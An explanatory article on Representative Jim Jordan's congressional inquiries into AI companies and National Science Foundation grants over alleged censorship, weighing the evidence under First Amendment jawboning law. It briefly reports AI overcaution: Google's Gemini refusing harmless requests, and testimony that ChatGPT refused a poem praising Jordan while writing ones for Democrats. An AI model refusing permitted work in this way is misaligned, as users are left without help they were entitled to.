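# Jim Jordan's investigations of AI companies over alleged censorship

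## Jordan's censorship investigations and the report on National Science Foundation grants

Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman from Ohio, chairs the US House Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department and civil liberties. Since 2023 he has used the committee to investigate what he regards as government censorship through private companies. He began with social media and turned to artificial intelligence in February 2024. The committee has since argued that federal work on misinformation, AI safety and AI bias gives officials a way to control speech. Its staff have written reports on federal research grants and the Biden administration's AI policy, and Jordan has sent letters to sixteen AI companies and issued subpoenas over foreign rules for online speech.

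Jordan entered Congress in January 2007 and in 2015 became the first chairman of the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives that he helped to found. He became chairman of the Judiciary Committee in January 2023, after Republicans won the House, and for the next two years also chaired its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government. Republicans lost the House in November 2026, and a week later they chose Jordan as their leader for the next Congress by 106 votes to 73, according to Parry and Castro (2026), in *Jim Jordan elected House Minority Leader after GOP midterm losses*. He had asked colleagues for their votes as someone "battle-tested on the oversight front", Rosenberg (2026) reported in *House Republicans Elect Jim Jordan to Lead Their Fight in Next Congress*. The majority party holds every committee chair, so Jordan will lose his chairmanship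 and Republicans will lose control of the committee's subpoenas when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the date given by Richardson (2026), in *What to know about Jim Jordan, the House Republicans' next leader*.

### What the committee can compel

A congressional inquiry often starts with a letter in which a chairman requests documents. The letter is not binding, but refusing it can lead to a subpoena, which is a binding order to produce records or testify. House rules let a committee give its chairman the power to issue subpoenas. Anyone who defies one risks a contempt vote by the full House and a referral to the Justice Department, or a civil suit. Jordan asked Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, for documents in August 2023 and subpoenaed them in September, according to Inside Higher Ed's *Misinformation research plows ahead—but so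 do detractors*.

An interim staff report has no legal force. The majority party's staff write it from records they have selected, and they can publish it without a committee vote or the minority's agreement. The documents they reproduce may be good evidence, but no judge has tested the staff's interpretation of them.

### The claim about social media

Jordan's opening statement in the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on the Weaponization of the Federal Government* (2024) summarizes the case he had been making for a year. He said White House staff told Facebook to take down posts they disagreed with, including a meme, and asked YouTube why it was not removing more "borderline" material that didn't break its rules. He said both companies "caved" because they needed good relations with the White House on policy, and he called this coercion.

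Dan Goldman, a New York Democrat on the panel, replied that the committee had interviewed more than 30 witnesses in private and that every one had denied any government coercion, pressure or threat. Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, answered with a February 2021 message in which, she said, a White House official demanded that Twitter take down a parody of one of President Biden's granddaughters. Such a demand is pressure in the ordinary sense, so Goldman's account was too sweeping. The legal case, however, depends on whether a threat backed the demand.

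The best-known support for Jordan came six months later, in August 2024, when Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's parent company Meta, wrote to him that senior Biden officials had "repeatedly pressured" the company for months in 2021 to remove COVID-19 content, including humour and satire. Zuckerberg called the pressure wrong and said he regretted not speaking out against it. Google gave the committee a similar account in September 2025. But Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had made its own decisions to remove content, and although he described officials' frustration, he did not mention any threatened penalty. His letter is strong evidence that the White House pushed hard, but weaker evidence that Meta had no choice.

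### Persuasion and coercion

The First Amendment restricts the government but leaves private companies free to moderate content by removing, restricting or demoting what users post. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it to change its decisions, but they may not threaten it into suppressing speech that the government could not suppress itself. Lawyers call informal government pressure of this kind "jawboning", and the line between lawful and unlawful jawboning comes mainly from two Supreme Court cases.

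In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to ask what they had done in response. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court struck the scheme down as informal censorship because of its practical effect. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (May 2024), the NRA alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. The test is whether a reasonable listener would, in context, understand the official's conduct as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider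 the official's wording, tone and regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

Jordan's account of Facebook and YouTube doesn't show that the companies perceived a threat, which this test requires. A company that complies because it wants goodwill has not necessarily perceived one, although a company that depends heavily on federal policy may perceive a threat in a fairly mild request.

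The Supreme Court could have applied the test to the Biden White House in *Murthy v. Missouri* (June 2024) but did not. Two states and five social media users had sued, and lower courts had ordered officials to stop pressing the platforms. The justices threw out the order by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the suit. To get an order about future conduct, the plaintiffs had to show that particular officials were likely to cause a particular platform to suppress their speech again. They could not, partly because the platforms had begun moderating the same topics before the officials contacted them and often used their own judgement afterwards. The majority did not rule on whether the officials had coerced anyone, so the decision neither cleared the Biden administration nor confirmed Jordan's charge. The three dissenting justices thought that at least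 one plaintiff had standing and a strong claim.

### The report on "Track F"

On 6 February 2024, while *Murthy* was still pending, Jordan's staff extended the argument to AI in an interim report. The House Judiciary Committee lists it as *The Weaponization of the National Science Foundation*, with a subtitle that accuses the agency of funding automated tools to censor speech "at scale" and of trying to cover this up. The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds much of American academic research. One of its programmes, the Convergence Accelerator, gives teams small grants to develop ideas, then large grants to the most promising. In 2021 the programme opened Track F, on "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". *NSF paid universities to develop AI censorship tools for social media*, published by The College Fix, reports that twelve teams received $750,000 each in September 2021 and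 six of them received a further $5 million each the next year, for a total of $39 million.

The staff concentrated on four projects that had received $13 million between them.

| Tool | Developer | NSF money | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiseDex | University of Michigan | $750,000 | Flag posts that break a platform's own misinformation rules |
| Search Lit | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $750,000 | Teach people to judge what they find online |
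| CourseCorrect | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $5.75 million | Show journalists where misinformation is spreading and help them correct it |
| Co-Insights | Meedan, a software nonprofit | $5.75 million | Gather suspect content aimed at Asian-American and Pacific Islander communities and supply fact-checks |

The staff worried mainly about scale. They wrote that AI tools could monitor far more speech than any team of people and could help build a censorship regime that was "instantaneous and largely invisible to its victims", as quoted by The Washington Times (2024). Jordan went further at the hearing that day, saying that the government was "weaponizing artificial intelligence tools to limit speech in real time".

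Some of the four tools come much closer to censorship than others, and WiseDex comes closest. According to its website, WiseDex would combine crowd judgements with AI to catch more rule-breaking posts, and a video showed platforms attaching warnings to such posts or removing them. The example was a post portraying approved COVID-19 vaccines as dangerous. A platform could have removed someone's post because of WiseDex, but the decision would have been the platform's, made under its own rules.

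Search Lit did not remove any content. Jordan quoted a line from a proposal, "Reactive content moderation is too slow and ineffective", as a warning of AI that could censor in real time. Greg Steube, a Florida Republican, later explained that the MIT team was arguing for a "proactive" set of tools to help groups such as veterans and military families deal with misinformation. The researchers were giving a reason to teach readers instead of moderating posts. Jordan had a better point about condescension, since the team did single out older people, rural communities and military families as unusually easy to mislead. But he overreached when he read out a passage about people who hold "the Bible and the Constitution as sacred" and attributed the attitude to the NSF, although by his own account it came from a proposal that researchers had sent to the agency.

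CourseCorrect was a dashboard for reporters, which Wisconsin later renamed Chime In. A university spokesman told The Federalist (*After Trump's Election, Several NSF-Funded Censorship Tools Go Missing*) that it avoided content moderation and promoted verified facts through the platforms' sponsored-content systems, which means it bought advertisements for corrections. Wagner, who worked on the project, told The College Fix that it "censors exactly no one", and by the spokesman's description he was right. One can still object to using public money to subsidise speech on one side of a disputed question, but that is a different complaint from censorship.

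Co-Insights is harder to classify. Community members could forward doubtful messages to a tip line and get fact-checks back, and Meedan told The Federalist that its tools were "opt-in and only provided additional information". Its pitch to the NSF was more ambitious. Meedan was using AI to monitor 750,000 blogs and media articles a day, and its slides listed "undermining trust in the mainstream media" as a kind of misinformation, with criticism of the New York Times among the examples. That is a political judgement, and even readers who share none of Jordan's other views might dislike it in a federally funded project. The staff also emphasized an email in which Meedan's research director, Scott Hale, described a "dream world" of access to everything the platforms had taken down. In the fuller text in The Washington Times, researchers would use that archive to "benchmark different automated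 detection approaches" without seeing the data directly. Hale wanted to measure how well detection systems worked on posts the platforms had already removed, though better detection could lead to more removals later.

### "The difficult responsibility of censorship"

The most effective evidence in the report was a quotation from notes for Michigan's first WiseDex presentation to the NSF, which Jordan read aloud as a single sentence. It described the service as helping people who set the rules at social media companies and want to "push responsibility for difficult judgment" onto an outsider "by externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship".

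The words are the team's own. Turley (2024), in *Externalizing the Difficult Responsibility of Censorship*, identifies the speaker as James Park of Michigan. But Turley, a law professor who welcomed the report, prints the passage with two gaps marked in it, and Jordan read it as if it were continuous. At the same hearing, Cammack read out more of the slides, including a line about helping platforms "get good PR for their actions on misinformation" and another about helping to "get people off our backs". The fragments look like alternative endings to one sales formula: "our service helps [customer], who wants [goal], by [method]". The customer is an executive at a social media company, and "our backs" are the company's.

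The full pitch is an offer to take over an unpopular job from the platforms, and someone at Michigan openly called that job censorship, so the word did not originate with Jordan's staff. But in this passage no government official picks the posts, and nobody threatens a platform that declines the service. Cammack used the passage to raise a stronger objection, about accountability. She argued that a company that can point to an outside referee no longer has to defend its own procedures.

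Jordan also told the hearing that Michigan had said this while asking for taxpayers' money. In the same passage he called WiseDex "NSF-funded", so the team probably gave the presentation after winning its first $750,000, while it was refining the idea. The remaining money it could seek was the second-stage grant, which the NSF refused. The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) reported the refusal on the day the staff report was published. WiseDex was the only one of the four tools built to get posts labelled or removed, so the refusal weakens the claim that the NSF was bent on automated censorship.

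Jordan's opening statement named no platform that had used any of the four tools. The Federalist, a conservative outlet, also named none when it reviewed the programme project by project in 2025. Paul Resnick, who directed WiseDex, told the outlet that the tool was "not currently active". The majority's witnesses qualified their claims. Lee Fang, an investigative journalist, said it would be censorship "if there is evidence" that anyone had used the contracts for that purpose. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, answered that "clearly there was" but gave no example. Katelynn Richardson, a reporter who had investigated the grants, described tools that "open the potential" for broader censorship.

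The report is worth considering as a warning about what could happen. An administration could fund a tool like WiseDex and later pressure platforms to adopt it, and few users would learn why a post had disappeared. Under *Vullo*, the pressure would be the violation, and the staff had no evidence of such pressure involving these grants. They did point to researchers who planned to embarrass slow-moving platforms with critical papers and blog posts, and called this coercion. But bad publicity from academics carries no threat of government action, even when a federal grant pays some of their salaries.

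AI models' own answers were a minor topic at the same hearing. Greg Lukianoff, president of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, testified that ChatGPT would write a poem praising any Democrat as the country's best politician but had refused to write one for Jordan. Stacey Plaskett, the panel's senior Democrat, entered into the record ChatGPT poems praising Jordan and ten other Republicans. Lukianoff conceded that the answers varied between attempts but maintained that they consistently favoured one side.

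### The cover-up charge, the subpoena and the replies

The staff had stronger documentary evidence for the charge that the NSF avoided scrutiny. In February 2023 Michael Pozmantier, the programme's manager, told six universities that the agency was not answering people "interested in attacking our programs or your projects", and added, "It's best if you also ignore it." The staff also found, according to The Washington Times, that officials took down videos and withheld information after requests from outlets they disliked. Notes from media planning sessions included advice that grantees stress the "pro-democracy" and "non-ideological" nature of their work, give examples from both sides and "use sports metaphors". Participants discussed a blacklist of outlets, and at least one Michigan researcher objected to how it would look.

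The staff had a point that a public agency should not choose which reporters to answer based on how friendly they are. But "cover-up" is too strong for the programme as a whole, since the NSF had published the call for proposals.

Hours after his staff published the report, Jordan subpoenaed the NSF for its side of the correspondence. The agency had already handed over roughly 300 pages, but Jordan wrote to its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that these left out "the highest priority documents". He said Congress needed them to gauge how far NSF officials had "coerced, pressured, worked with, or relied upon" technology companies and third parties to censor speech.

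An NSF spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the agency "does not engage in censorship and has no role in content policies" and that Congress had directed it to study technologies such as deepfakes and how people interact with them. Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, Valerie Foushee and Haley Stevens, objected that their committee had exclusive jurisdiction over the NSF. In their statement, *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), they accused Jordan of a year-long campaign of intimidation and said that online mobs had sent death threats to researchers, including students. They called the report baseless but did not address any of its documents.

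FIRE raised a less partisan objection. Its president, Lukianoff, had testified at the majority's invitation and wanted limits on jawboning, but the organisation thought Jordan's way of investigating it could endanger free inquiry. When the committee subpoenaed misinformation researchers at Stanford, FIRE's *Statement on congressional letters and subpoenas to researchers studying ‘misinformation’* warned that demands on academics about their research raised "serious red flags".

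### The grants cancelled in 2025

At the February 2024 hearing Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, submitted a draft bill to bar federal spending on disinformation research grants. President Trump's administration later achieved much of this without a statute. On 18 April 2025 the NSF began cancelling grants for ongoing research, including work on diversity programmes and misinformation, according to The New York Times' *National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (2025). Panchanathan, who had received Jordan's subpoena, signed the National Science Foundation's new statement of priorities, *Updates on priorities* (2025). It rules out support for research on combating misinformation if the research could be used against protected speech to advance "a preferred narrative". It allows no appeal against cancellations, though a federal court in California ordered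 the reinstatement of some cancelled awards that June.

The NSF attributed its new policy on misinformation research to a presidential action of 20 January 2025. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *'Misinformation' Researchers Are Losing It After Trump Admin Cuts More Funding* identifies this as Trump's order on "Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship". Richardson's own news organisation had reason to credit Jordan's inquiry, since she had testified in it, but it too traced the cuts to the order. No source links the cancellations to Jordan's report. His work may well have influenced the order, which repeats his accusation of the previous two years that Biden officials censored Americans through private companies, but the only evidence for this is the similarity and the timing.

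The new policy came late for the four tools. WiseDex had stalled without its second grant, Search Lit had received only first-stage money, and Meedan had ended Co-Insights in 2024. Only CourseCorrect, since renamed, still had NSF funding when The Federalist asked.

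## The December 2024 report on the Biden administration's AI policy

On 18 December 2024, ten months after the report on National Science Foundation grants, Jordan's staff published a second interim report on AI, *Censorship's Next Frontier*. While the earlier report dealt with a handful of research projects, this one covered most of the Biden administration's AI policy and argued that federal officials were acquiring the power to decide what AI models may generate. In *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican on the Weaponization Subcommittee, promoted it as a follow-up to the earlier report.

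### From "safety" to speech

The report describes two threats, the use of AI to censor people and the censorship of AI models themselves. The first was the fear behind the report on the grants. The second is possible because a chatbot's answers depend on the text it learned from and on the tuning and filters its developer adds afterwards. Anyone who can influence those choices can make a model leave out a fact or decline a question, and the user has no deleted post to cite as evidence.

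The staff then list the steps that they believe gave the government this influence. The main steps began with a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, and ended with testing agreements signed by the AI Safety Institute, an office the administration set up inside NIST.

| Step | Date | Binding on companies? | On bias or content | On security |
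|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | January 2023 | No | Advises developers to manage "harmful bias" | Advises them to make systems safe, secure and resilient |
| Voluntary commitments by sixteen companies | July 2023 to July 2024 | No | Testing for bias and research on it; labels for AI-made images and audio | Testing for help with weapons and hacking; protection against theft of models |
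| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | In part | Enforcement of discrimination law; guidance on labelling AI content | Mandatory reports on the most powerful models |
| AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024 | No | None specified | Access to major models before and after release |

Most of these measures were voluntary, which makes it harder to argue that the government controlled the companies. The staff argued that companies went along because they feared retaliation from an administration that was promising to regulate them. If so, a request to reduce "bias" or "misinformation" was in effect an order to change models' output, and "safety" was used to mean policing speech.

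Lukianoff, FIRE's president, had raised this worry with Jordan's subcommittee at the February 2024 hearing. Lukianoff (2024), in *Greg Lukianoff testimony before the House Judiciary Committee, February 6, 2024*, warned that a "regulatory panic" could let a few Americans decide which ideas and questions everyone else may pursue "in the name of 'safety' or 'alignment'". Alignment is the field's word for making an AI system behave as people intend. Lukianoff described this as a possibility and didn't name any existing order or agreement as an example, while the staff argued that it was already happening.

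They made four recommendations for legislation:

1. Keep the federal government out of private companies' decisions about AI algorithms and training data where these concern misinformation or bias.
2. Ban federal funding for censorship-related research, including research into the fairness or bias of private AI models.
3. Stop working with foreign governments on AI rules that lead to the censorship of lawful speech.
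4. Avoid needless AI regulation, since it gives officials leverage over companies.

### What the order and the commitments required

Most of Executive Order 14110 told federal agencies what to do. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* and classes it as applying mainly to government. The main exception was section 4.2, which required companies developing "dual-use foundation models" to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

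The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defines dual-use foundation models as large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its examples are models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control by deception. Companies had to report their training plans, their protection against theft and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but they did not need approval before releasing a model. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, this duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a level that no publicly known model had reached at the time.

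The order's text gives the staff some support. It defines red-teaming as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", and companies had to report the results of tests "based on guidance developed by NIST". If NIST had told developers to test for discriminatory answers, a mandatory report could have covered what a chatbot says about race or sex. NIST's July 2024 companion to its framework, which the order had also requested, lists "harmful bias", hateful content and "information integrity" among twelve risks of generative AI. But that document was advisory, and the institute's draft guidance for dual-use models, issued the same month, dealt with deliberate misuse such as weapons development and cyberattacks. Officials could therefore have used security reporting to supervise lawful speech, but nothing indicates that they did.

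The order's main passages on bias concern decisions about people. Section 7 directed the attorney general to support enforcement of "existing Federal laws" against discrimination and called for guidance on hiring, tenant screening and lending. A landlord who relies on an automated system that rejects qualified tenants because of their race may be breaking the Fair Housing Act of 1968, and those rejections aren't expressions of opinion.

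The voluntary commitments are closer to what the staff describe. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight of them. The first calls for companies to test new models internally and with outside experts, with particular attention to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems; self-replication; and "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination". The sixth calls for public reports that cover fairness and bias, and the seventh for research on avoiding "harmful bias". The other five cover sharing information about risks, preventing theft, finding vulnerabilities, labelling AI-made audio and images, and applying AI to problems such as cancer. The document doesn't mention misinformation or political viewpoints.

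Supporters of the commitments could be selective too. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, welcomed them as testing for "bio, cyber, self-replication, and so on", without naming bias, which they also covered.

The AI Safety Institute's agreements are the staff's weakest evidence. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes early access to models, joint research and feedback on "potential safety improvements", but no power to block a release. The institute published the results of two pre-release tests in 2024, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and one of OpenAI's o1 on the same day as Jordan's report. Both measured skill in biology, hacking and software development, and the first also measured how easily users could bypass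 the model's safeguards. Such testing can affect what a model will write, since a developer may respond by making it refuse to help design a pathogen, but that refusal applies equally to conservatives and progressives.

### Whether the companies could refuse

The administration had leverage, and its officials said so. The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House said in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was also moving "urgently on regulatory action". By July 2023, the month of the first signing, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation of OpenAI, partly over whether ChatGPT made false statements that harmed people's reputations.

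Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, was the bluntest. He told National Public Radio that the government would use "every lever that we have" to enforce the commitments, KSL reported in *Top AI developers commit to security testing, clear labeling of AI-generated content*. A company that depended on federal contracts or expected a merger review might well have taken that seriously.

The *Vullo* test, however, requires a threat aimed at speech. Zients was talking about a package of pledges that the companies had already agreed to, most of which did not concern the content of models' output. His remark is better evidence that the companies would have found it hard to withdraw than that he forced them to join. He also said that legislation was needed, and KSL reported that the agreements specified no remedy if a company failed to comply. Jordan's staff produced no message in which an official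 threatened an AI company over a model's answers. Their case about social media was stronger on this point because they had White House emails demanding the removal of particular posts.

The companies also had their own reasons to sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that new regulation was in order. In his testimony, Lukianoff said he feared "regulatory capture", in which established firms welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That is a serious objection to Biden's policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the staff's account that the same firms were coerced.

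The report's most informative witness on this point, a Google employee, testified that external testing was the only commitment the company did not already meet. This supports the staff's case a little, because it suggests that the White House obtained something new, and the external tests were supposed to cover bias among other things. But it also means that Google was already researching bias and reporting on it before the White House asked, so the commitments can't have caused that work.

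### The Gemini images

The report's most familiar example of a distorted model was Google's Gemini. In February 2024, users found that its image generator inaccurately placed people of many races in historical scenes, including Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google suspended the generation of images of people within days. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

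The episode supports part of the staff's argument. A developer's hidden, well-intentioned adjustment caused a widely used product to misrepresent history, and users could tell only because the pictures were absurd. A similar adjustment to written answers would be much harder to notice.

On the government's role, the staff wrote only that federal pressure "may have" been a cause. Their evidence was that the commitments and the executive order came before Gemini's images and also dealt with bias. They had no document or witness connecting federal pressure to the images, even though they had taken testimony from Google. A simpler explanation is that Google probably overdid a correction that was already common in the industry. Early image generators tended to draw white men when asked for a chief executive, which embarrassed the companies that made them. In July 2022, a year before the voluntary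 commitments and six months before NIST published its framework, OpenAI announced that it had adjusted its DALL-E 2 generator to produce more diverse people when a request did not specify race or sex.

### The argument over "harmful bias"

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "bias" means. The voluntary commitments never define "harmful bias", which could mean a face-recognition system that misidentifies Black people more often than white people, a chatbot that insults a religion, or one that gives a conservative answer about immigration. Officials who wanted to suppress conservative answers could claim to be working on face-recognition errors. *AI and Technologies of Freedom in the Age of “Weaponized” Government*, from the free-market R Street Institute, develops Lukianoff's point along these lines. It argues that everyone favours safe and aligned AI in the abstract, but people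 disagree about which values a model should be aligned with, and regulation would let officials decide.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court's majority treated a platform's selection and arrangement of other people's posts as expression protected by the First Amendment, and said the government may not interfere just to get a better balance of views. AI developers can argue that choosing training data and tuning a model's answers are similar editorial acts, but courts haven't settled the question. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If developers do have this protection, it applies whatever their politics, and would cover both Google's decision to diversify its pictures and a rival's decision not to.

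The day before Jordan's staff published their report, a bipartisan House task force on AI, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Ted Lieu, published its own. The 253-page report made 89 recommendations (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that often defends unpopular speakers, welcomed the task force's recognition of "serious risks of discrimination and bias", particularly in police use of face recognition. The task force described such bias as a defect to be fixed and traced it to a system's design, its training data or mistakes by its users. Jordan's staff, by contrast, proposed ending funding for research on AI bias.

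Existing law favours the task force's approach where AI systems make decisions about people. Adam Thierer, an R Street analyst who opposes most new AI regulation, told a House committee that civil rights and consumer law already cover AI. *Adam Thierer Testimony* cites a joint statement in which the heads of four enforcement agencies under Biden affirmed that their existing powers applied to automated systems. This evidence makes Biden's enforcement of discrimination law look ordinary, but it also supports the staff's claim that much new regulation is unnecessary.

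The staff's first and fourth recommendations are defensible as precautions, but the proposed ban on research is harder to defend. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, most of them commercial, and found that many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Read literally, the ban would rule out public funding for a study like that. It would also rule out funding to study whether chatbots favour Democrats, which Lukianoff had told the same subcommittee was a real problem.

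### Jordan's own words in 2025 and 2026

The staff wrote *Censorship's Next Frontier*, and Jordan himself said little about AI safety or regulation in the two years that followed. Apart from his March 2025 letters to AI companies about censorship, his clearest statement was a joint one with four other Republican leaders on 20 March 2026. In the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026), they welcomed a legislative plan from the Trump administration and said Congress must act to beat China, give innovators "much-needed certainty" and protect consumers and children. The statement doesn't mention censorship, bias or the testing of powerful models.

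It commits Jordan to some federal legislation on AI, which is compatible with his staff's advice to avoid "needless" regulation but leaves unclear which regulation he considers necessary. Other Republicans have done more of the detailed work. Darrell Issa, who chaired a Judiciary subcommittee, gave the Republican opening statement at its September 2025 hearing on state AI laws, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2025). He argued against "a patchwork of conflicting state laws", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025). In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

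### The end of the order and the growth of testing

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (CounselStack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he ordered a review of every policy and action agencies had taken under it (Federal Register, 2025). The staff report, published a month before the revocation, probably didn't cause it, since the Republican platform had already promised repeal in July 2024.

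The Trump administration adopted the report's language. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. Trump signed his order on "woke AI" the same day.

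The government kept and expanded the testing agreements, which Jordan's staff had counted among the steps towards control. In May 2026 CAISI signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the government evaluate models before release, and it renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Trump's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, and every major American developer was taking part, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). It had still not published the framework in September, CBS News reported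 in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

If voluntary testing is coercive whenever the government has power over the companies, Trump's version is as coercive as Biden's. Trump's may be easier to abuse, because outsiders can see less of it. The testing body has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

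## The March 2025 letters to sixteen AI companies

On 13 March 2025, three months after his staff published *Censorship's Next Frontier*, Jordan wrote to sixteen technology companies asking for evidence that the report had lacked. If officials had threatened a company in writing over its model's answers, the company should have had copies.

The letters went to Adobe, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These are exactly the companies that had signed the voluntary commitments, which is why the list includes Palantir and Salesforce, though neither is known for a public chatbot. xAI, which makes one, was left out because it had never signed, although the omission could look like a favour to its owner, Elon Musk, who was then advising President Trump.

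### What Jordan asked for

Jordan wanted to know whether the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies to censor speech, according to MLex's *US House Judiciary seeks documents about pressure on AI firms* (2025). In an announcement carried by the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the committee said the answers would "inform legislative reforms" to protect civil liberties. That stated purpose matters legally because the Supreme Court said in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that Congress may investigate to help it legislate but has no power to expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure.

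The request covered 1 January 2020 to 20 January 2025, a period that began more than a year before Biden took office and before Anthropic and Inflection AI existed. Jordan gave the companies two weeks, until 27 March, to hand over the material and told them to preserve their records. The letters weren't binding, but destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry can be a crime.

The request was broad enough that it could cover communications involving no attempt to control political speech. Jordan asked for documents and communications "referring or relating to" the moderation, deletion or suppression of content, and singled out the administration's work on "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". When a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a pathogen, its developer has suppressed some output, so an email to the AI Safety Institute about how reliably the model refuses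 could fall within the request. So could a company's exchange with a civil rights agency about a hiring tool that marks down older applicants.

Jordan had reason to ask so broadly, because his staff believed officials had phrased their demands in terms of safety and fairness. A request limited to messages about "censorship" would have missed such demands. But even a large number of responsive documents would prove very little, because a company could truthfully hand over thousands of pages about bias and safety testing that contained no threats.

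### Letters, not subpoenas

Two technology outlets wrongly reported that Jordan had subpoenaed the companies. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* said he had sent sixteen subpoenas, and The Verge's *House GOP subpoenas Big Tech for evidence that Biden made AI woke* referred to "letters accompanying the subpoenas". Billy House's *Key House Republican Pushes Apple, Microsoft in Online Censorship Fight* (2025), published by Bloomberg, correctly reported that he had sent letters to the companies' top executives.

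The House Judiciary Committee's own index, *Letters*, shows that the sixteen AI companies received letters rather than subpoenas. It lists all sixteen as letters or as correspondence from the chairman "for information", and labels other items from the same weeks "Subpoena". Those include eight subpoenas of 26 February 2025 about foreign censorship, five of which went to companies that also received the AI letter: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. That overlap may be why the AI letters have been mistaken for subpoenas.

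Jordan's letters did not force the sixteen companies to open their files, so a company that ignored him had not defied a legal order. But the five companies he had recently subpoenaed knew that he was willing to issue more subpoenas.

### What came of the request

No company is known to have answered the letters publicly, and the committee has announced no documents, interviews or findings from them. Its index, which runs to 22 July 2026, lists no further letter to the sixteen companies on the subject. But the index is incomplete, as it omits the subpoena that Jordan sent OpenAI in November 2025, so the companies may have handed over documents that it doesn't record.

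The index lists letters "on Subpoena" to ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, dated 16 March 2026, but these belong to a separate inquiry and are not a follow-up. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), those subpoenas cover communications with foreign regulators, and the "thousands of internal documents" the companies had produced were about the European Union and its member states.

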